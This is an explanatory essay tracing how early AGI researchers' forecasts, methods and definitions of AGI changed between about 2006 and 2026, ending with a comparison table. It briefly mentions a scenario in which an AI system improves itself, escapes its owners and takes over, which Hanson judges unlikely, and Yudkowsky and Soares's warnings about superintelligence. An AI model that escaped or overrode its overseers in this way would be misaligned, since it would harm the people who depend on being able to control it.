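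By Legg's definition, a machine that matched typical people on 99.9% of 5,000 tasks would not be AGI, because it would still fail five. Most people would fail too, because hardly anyone does everything as well as a typical person. Many healthy adults can't read a map, for example. So a machine could be better than most people at most mental work for years before Legg would call it AGI.

His definition, however, no longer includes physical skill. The brain design that impressed him in 2009 included control of movement, but minimal AGI covers only thinking. He told Fry that robots would probably not be ready to work as plumbers when AI first matches people at thinking, and would take even longer to compete on price.

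If by "roughly human level" he meant the full range of human thought, his forecast has moved from 2028 to somewhere between 2031 and 2034. The new dates are still within the 90% range he gave in 2009, which ended in 2036.

Legg still thinks some of the algorithms are missing. He told Fry that bigger models and more data would not be enough by themselves. Some weaknesses, such as in reasoning about what is in a picture, need the right kind of data, while others, such as in learning on the job, need changes to the algorithms and architecture.

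His 2009 guesses about methods were mixed. He mentioned deep belief networks, liquid computation and slow feature analysis, none of which is how the leading models work today. But he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce powerful models that predict their input at many levels, and GPT-2 came out in 2019.

He has also become more confident that machines will far surpass human intelligence. In 2011 he thought that a human-level machine might improve itself very fast or not at all, because even a perfect algorithm might get sharply diminishing returns from extra computing power. By 2025 he was certain that human intelligence was not the upper limit. He compared the brain's 20 watts with a data centre's 200 megawatts, its signals at 30 metres a second with the speed of light, and its 100 or so pulses a second with 10 billion. The machine figures are higher by factors of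 ten million, ten million and a hundred million. These differences show that a machine can do far more computing than a brain, but not how much more intelligence the extra computing would produce, which was the uncertainty he raised in 2011.

### The proto-AGI forecast

In 2011, Legg also forecast a proto-AGI within eight years, by the end of 2019. He meant a single system that could see, hear, move, use language and cope with new problems.

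By the deadline, all the parts existed separately. Neural networks identified objects in photographs and transcribed speech, GPT-2 generated passable paragraphs, and OpenAI had trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

Lukasz Kaiser, who had contributed to Goertzel's first AGI book, came closest to building a single system. *One Model To Learn Them All*, a 2017 paper he wrote with colleagues at Google, describes one network trained on eight tasks, including labelling images, transcribing speech and translating between languages. But the network could not control a body, and nobody had shown that it could solve unfamiliar problems.

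Legg's forecast did not come true by its date. DeepMind's Gato came much closer to it in May 2022. This single network had learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding a conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. But it could not process sound, and it usually needed some extra training to do a new task.

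In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, which added robot actions to a model that already handled text, images and sound. The proto-AGI was therefore about two and a half years late if Gato counts, even though it could not process sound, and about five years late otherwise.

Legg predicted that he would see such a system, and few people were better placed to get one built, as he had been helping to run DeepMind since 2010. Given Kaiser's network, it is plausible that a laboratory might have built one in 2019 if anyone had really tried, but that possibility does not fulfill the forecast.

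Legg had imagined a machine with basic ability in everything, but the abilities developed very unevenly, with language advancing much faster than movement. He told Fry that current systems speak about 150 languages, far more than any person, but struggle to count the lines that meet at one point of a diagram.

The proto-AGI took 30% to 65% longer than Legg had allowed. If AGI is late in the same proportion, his median forecast of 2027 becomes 2031 to 2036. This adjustment is crude and rests on only one missed forecast, and another of his remarks to Kruel supports the early end of that range. When Kruel asked what milestone would show that human-level AI was within five years, Legg suggested a machine that learns a really wide range of games from raw perception and applies what it learns in one game to others. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games in 2026 comes fairly close to that, although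 the games are simple and played on grids.

### Kurzweil, Goertzel, Hanson and Yudkowsky

Kurzweil hasn't moved his dates either. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. But his definition has become harder to meet. His bet with Kapor required only that a machine pass a Turing test. In June 2024 he told the *Guardian* that AGI means AI that can do everything any human can do, but better. He expected AGI at about the same time as human-level AI, though he allowed a few more years for skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

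Kurzweil once expected much of the software for AGI to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but he now gives most of the credit to deep learning and cheap computing. This change was easy for him because his argument had always centred on the price of computing.

Goertzel suggested in 2006 that a singularity could be ten years away if people really tried. At a conference in Panama in early 2024, he called it quite plausible that human-level AGI would come within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032. His earliest date had moved from about 2016 to 2027. But the 2006 remark depended on an effort that few people were then willing to make, and by 2024 companies were spending billions of dollars on AGI.

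Hanson remains sceptical about sudden change. In a March 2023 blog post, *AI Risk, Again*, he still thought it unlikely that one system would improve itself so quickly that it escaped its owners and took over. He judges AI progress mainly by how much human work machines have replaced, and gives little weight to high exam scores. He has since argued that a shrinking world population could stall innovation before machines can do most jobs. If he is right, human-level AI could be much further away than any of the others think.

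Yudkowsky has changed his mind more than anyone else in the group. In 2001 he thought he could build the first seed AI on a cluster of ordinary computers. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. They decline to predict the year superintelligence will be built, because they think the outcome is much easier to foresee than the date.

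Yudkowsky's view of the method has changed almost as much. He had compared neural networks to an earthworm's brain and planned a mind whose designers understood every level. Companies instead train a network by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, without knowing what most of the numbers do. He and Soares describe this as growing a mind instead of crafting one. In March 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected the technology to get. He doesn't claim to know whether language models will reach general intelligence, but he now fears that a method nobody understands could produce it.

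Yudkowsky also writes less about general intelligence than about superintelligence, a mind much better than any human at nearly every mental task. Superintelligence is well beyond Legg's minimal AGI, so someone could accept Legg's date without expecting superintelligence for many years.

### Schmidhuber, Hutter and the new models

Schmidhuber can fairly claim to have backed the right family of methods. In 2006 he placed most hope in recurrent neural networks, but the transformer later replaced his own recurrent network, Long Short-Term Memory, as the standard network for language. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, which he published with Imanol Schlag and Kazuki Irie in 2021, argues that one kind of transformer is equivalent to a network he had described in 1991.

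For each word, the model calculates three lists of numbers: a key **k**, a value **v** and a query **q**. It stores the word by adding the product of its value and key to a table of weights *W*, and it looks things up by multiplying this table by the query:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad W_t q_t = \sum_{i \le t} (k_i \cdot q_t)\, v_i$$

The first equation describes a recurrent network with a memory of fixed size. The sum in the second describes a transformer, in which the weight of each earlier word depends on how well its key matches the query. Both equations give exactly the same answer.

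This is true only of the simplified transformer, however. The usual kind rescales the matches so that the best ones dominate, and its memory grows with the text. The equations therefore show that Schmidhuber's 1991 design is closely related to the modern transformer, but not that the two are the same. As for timing, in 2006 he cautiously described a historical pattern that converges around 2040. He told the Guardian in 2023 that he still expected AI to surpass human intelligence and then lose interest in people.

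Hutter never relied on a predicted date for AGI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he looked back on ten years of work, called AIXI a "sound and complete mathematical model" of a superintelligent agent, and complained that most AI researchers avoided discussing intelligence. He later joined DeepMind. In 2023 he, Grégoire Delétang and other colleagues connected his theory with language models in *Language Modeling Is Compression*.

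A good predictor can shrink a file. If a model gives the next symbol a probability *p*, a computer can store that symbol in about −log₂ *p* bits. A symbol with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore make the file smaller. AIXI likewise gives more weight to shorter descriptions of its past observations.

Delétang and his colleagues tested DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text. It compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard image format, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. These results are evidence that learning to predict text can produce more general abilities.

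These figures leave out the size of the model, but in Hutter's theory the length of the program counts. Chinchilla has 70 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending the model along with a compressed one-gigabyte file would mean sending more than 140 times as much data as the original file. The model is a good explanation in Hutter's sense only if people use it on an enormous amount of data.

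Hutter still defines intelligence the same way, but his methods have changed. In 2009 he and Veness used predictors that looked back at most 96 bits, whereas his team now treats very large neural networks as approximations to the ideal predictor.

### Do language models lack something essential?

Wang has changed his views least of all. He still gives no date and still wants a single logic that learns from experience. In the February 2026 version of his introduction, Wang complains that many people treat AGI and large language models as the same thing, and he separates four meanings of the "G". A general system might be one that:

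- can solve all problems, a goal he says no AGI researcher has proposed;
- can solve all problems that humans can solve, the meaning that makes language models look like the right path;
- can solve all computable problems, which is roughly AIXI's claim;
- can *try* to solve all problems it can represent, which is roughly what NARS does.

A higher test score won't persuade someone who prefers the fourth meaning. Wang also warns that people often credit a system with an ability after a single success. A model that proves one hard theorem, for example, may be unable to prove most others of the same difficulty. Since he defines intelligence as adapting with too little knowledge and time, he cares most about what a system does after training. In an ordinary language model, the connections stay fixed while people use it.

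Several of the others have made related criticisms, each with a different remedy:

- Goertzel argued in a 2023 paper, *Generative AI vs. AGI*, that language models were weak at reasoning in many steps and at real originality. He thought they could be valuable parts of a larger system.
- Voss and Mlađan Jovanović wrote in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) that purely statistical methods were unlikely to lead to AGI, which has to form concepts and learn by itself as it goes.
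- Hawkins, in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), proposed that the neocortex contains about 150,000 columns, each of which learns its own models of objects through movement. The columns then vote on what they are sensing. A program trained on fixed data has no equivalent of this movement.
- Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested in 2023 that language models should work together with explicit knowledge like Cyc's, partly so that people could check their reasoning.

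All of these critics were promoting their own designs, so their criticism calls for some caution. But people at the laboratories agree with part of it. Legg named continual learning as a weakness in 2025, and Hassabis listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning in an interview cited by Tom's Guide. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian report on an essay by Tim Genewein of DeepMind, adds forming fundamentally new concepts. It says researchers have not agreed whether extending existing architectures can fix such problems or whether the field needs new ones.

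Legg gave the best reply on the Google DeepMind podcast. He sees no fundamental obstacle because he thinks developers can add what is missing to existing models. To learn continually, a system could put new information in a separate store, much as people remember particular events, and look it up when needed. Its developers could then train the useful parts into the main model.

The second step matters because relying on notes has two problems. Suppose an assistant writes 2,000 words of notes every working day. A model that can read a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, can take in all its notes for 375 working days, or about a year and a half. After that, it has to choose which notes to reread. Even before then, reading about a skill such as swimming is different from having practised it. Training the experience into the network would address both problems, but it must not damage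 what the network already knows.

The critics have been only partly right so far. Goertzel's complaint about reasoning in many steps is much weaker now that models solve research-level mathematics problems. The complaint about continual learning is still a good argument that today's models are incomplete, but not that researchers have to start again with a different design. NARS, OpenCog and Voss's system have not shown that they can learn continually on anything like the scale of a human job either.

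If Legg's plan works, people will probably disagree about who was right. Wang could say the system succeeded because it finally learned from experience, while a developer at a large laboratory could say it was a language model with a better memory.

### What became of the community

The AGI conference still meets every year. The 2025 meeting took place in Reykjavik, and the organizers have announced AGI-26 as the 19th in the series. They claim that more than 500 people attend each year, including online viewers, compared with about 40 at the 2006 workshop. The 2025 keynote speakers included Richard Sutton, AGI Society chair Goertzel, and a research manager from Meta. Henry Minsky, a company founder and the son of Marvin Minsky, also spoke.

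The page for AGI-26 lists Hutter, Schmidhuber, Yoshua Bengio and Peter Norvig among its headline figures, but elsewhere it describes several of them as speakers from earlier years, so the list doesn't prove that they attended AGI-26.

The conference is still poor by the standards of the field it named. Its four paper prizes for 2025 came to $3,500 in total.

Many of the old projects survive, at least nominally. Wang lists 12 besides ChatGPT and says all are very active. The list includes NARS, OpenCog, AIXI, Cyc, Soar, LIDA and Hawkins's memory model. But he copied his descriptions from the projects' own websites, and many of them are old. The one for OpenCog still mentions the Nao robot experiments of about 2010. Goertzel has since moved on to a redesigned version called OpenCog Hyperon, and Hawkins to the Thousand Brains Project, which is building software around his theory of columns.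 Lenat and Franklin both died in 2023, so other people now have to carry on Cyc and LIDA.

AERA, one of the less familiar projects on Wang's list, is based on an idea close to Yudkowsky's seed AI. It starts with a small amount of code from its designers and builds models of cause and effect from its own experience. Its developers say it is the only existing system that can improve itself recursively within limits. This is a very large claim for a project that few people outside the community know.

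Other members went to the companies that now dominate the field. Legg founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Hutter and Veness later joined DeepMind, while Kaiser went to Google and then to OpenAI. The Singularity Institute unintentionally helped DeepMind, since Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of the company's first large investors, through the institute's annual conference.

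Legg had thought about how to organise such work before he started the company. *2009 shane legg funding safe agi* quotes a post in which he said the institute believed that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system could be safe. He thought that relying on a single, highly constrained effort "spells almost certain failure". He wanted a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress, but he ended up building a team of his own.

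The meaning of "artificial general intelligence" has changed the most. Legg told Fry that he had meant it as the name of a field of study, but people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive. This use of the term referred to a kind of machine and needed a definition, and he wondered whether he should have given one at the start. He finds that people who disagree with him about dates often just mean something different by AGI, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen.

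Companies have since written their own definitions. Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. OpenAI defines it as the ability to do most economically valuable mental work, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Legg doubted that GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's standard, although the company's president had said that AGI was here. Whether AGI has been reached can also affect contracts. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel would check any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

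In September 2026, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute to study what AGI will mean for society (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Legg is one of its three leaders. The institute introduces itself with the words "As we near AGI" and calls DeepMind the laboratory that pioneered the field. This overstates DeepMind's role, since the company was founded four years after the Bethesda workshop, though Legg did help to name the field.

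### Then and now

A dash means that the statements discussed above include no date.

| Person | Date then | Latest date | Method, then and now | Meaning of AGI, then and now | Year of latest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | 65% chance by 2028 | New learning algorithms, with hints from the brain; now large models with better memory and continual learning | "Roughly human level"; now typical human thinking, with no body needed | 2026 |
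| Wang | – | – | One logic that learns from experience; unchanged | Adapting with too little knowledge and time; unchanged | 2026 |
| Yudkowsky | – | – | A seed AI that its designers understand; now fears that trained networks may be enough | General intelligence; now mainly superintelligence | 2025 |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | 2029 | Cheap computing and reverse-engineering the brain; now cheap computing and deep learning | Passing a Turing test; now doing everything any human can, but better | 2024 |
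| Goertzel | Perhaps 2016, with enough effort | 2027–2032 | Many processes sharing one network; now possibly with language models among the parts | Learning and generalising to new areas; little changed | 2024 |
| Hanson | Perhaps centuries, from his survey begun in 2012 | – | Many small insights; little changed | Doing most human jobs; little changed | 2023 or later |
| Schmidhuber | Around 2040, with doubts | – | Recurrent networks; now stresses their kinship with transformers | Outperforming most people in many valuable areas; now surpassing human intelligence | 2023 |
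| Hutter | – | – | Approximating AIXI with small predictors; now with large neural networks | Success across all computable environments; unchanged | 2023 |
| Voss | – | – | A few closely integrated functions that learn; little changed | The ability to acquire knowledge in any domain; unchanged | 2023 |
| Hawkins | – | – | A memory that stores and predicts sequences; now many models learned through movement | Learning as the neocortex does; little changed | 2021 |
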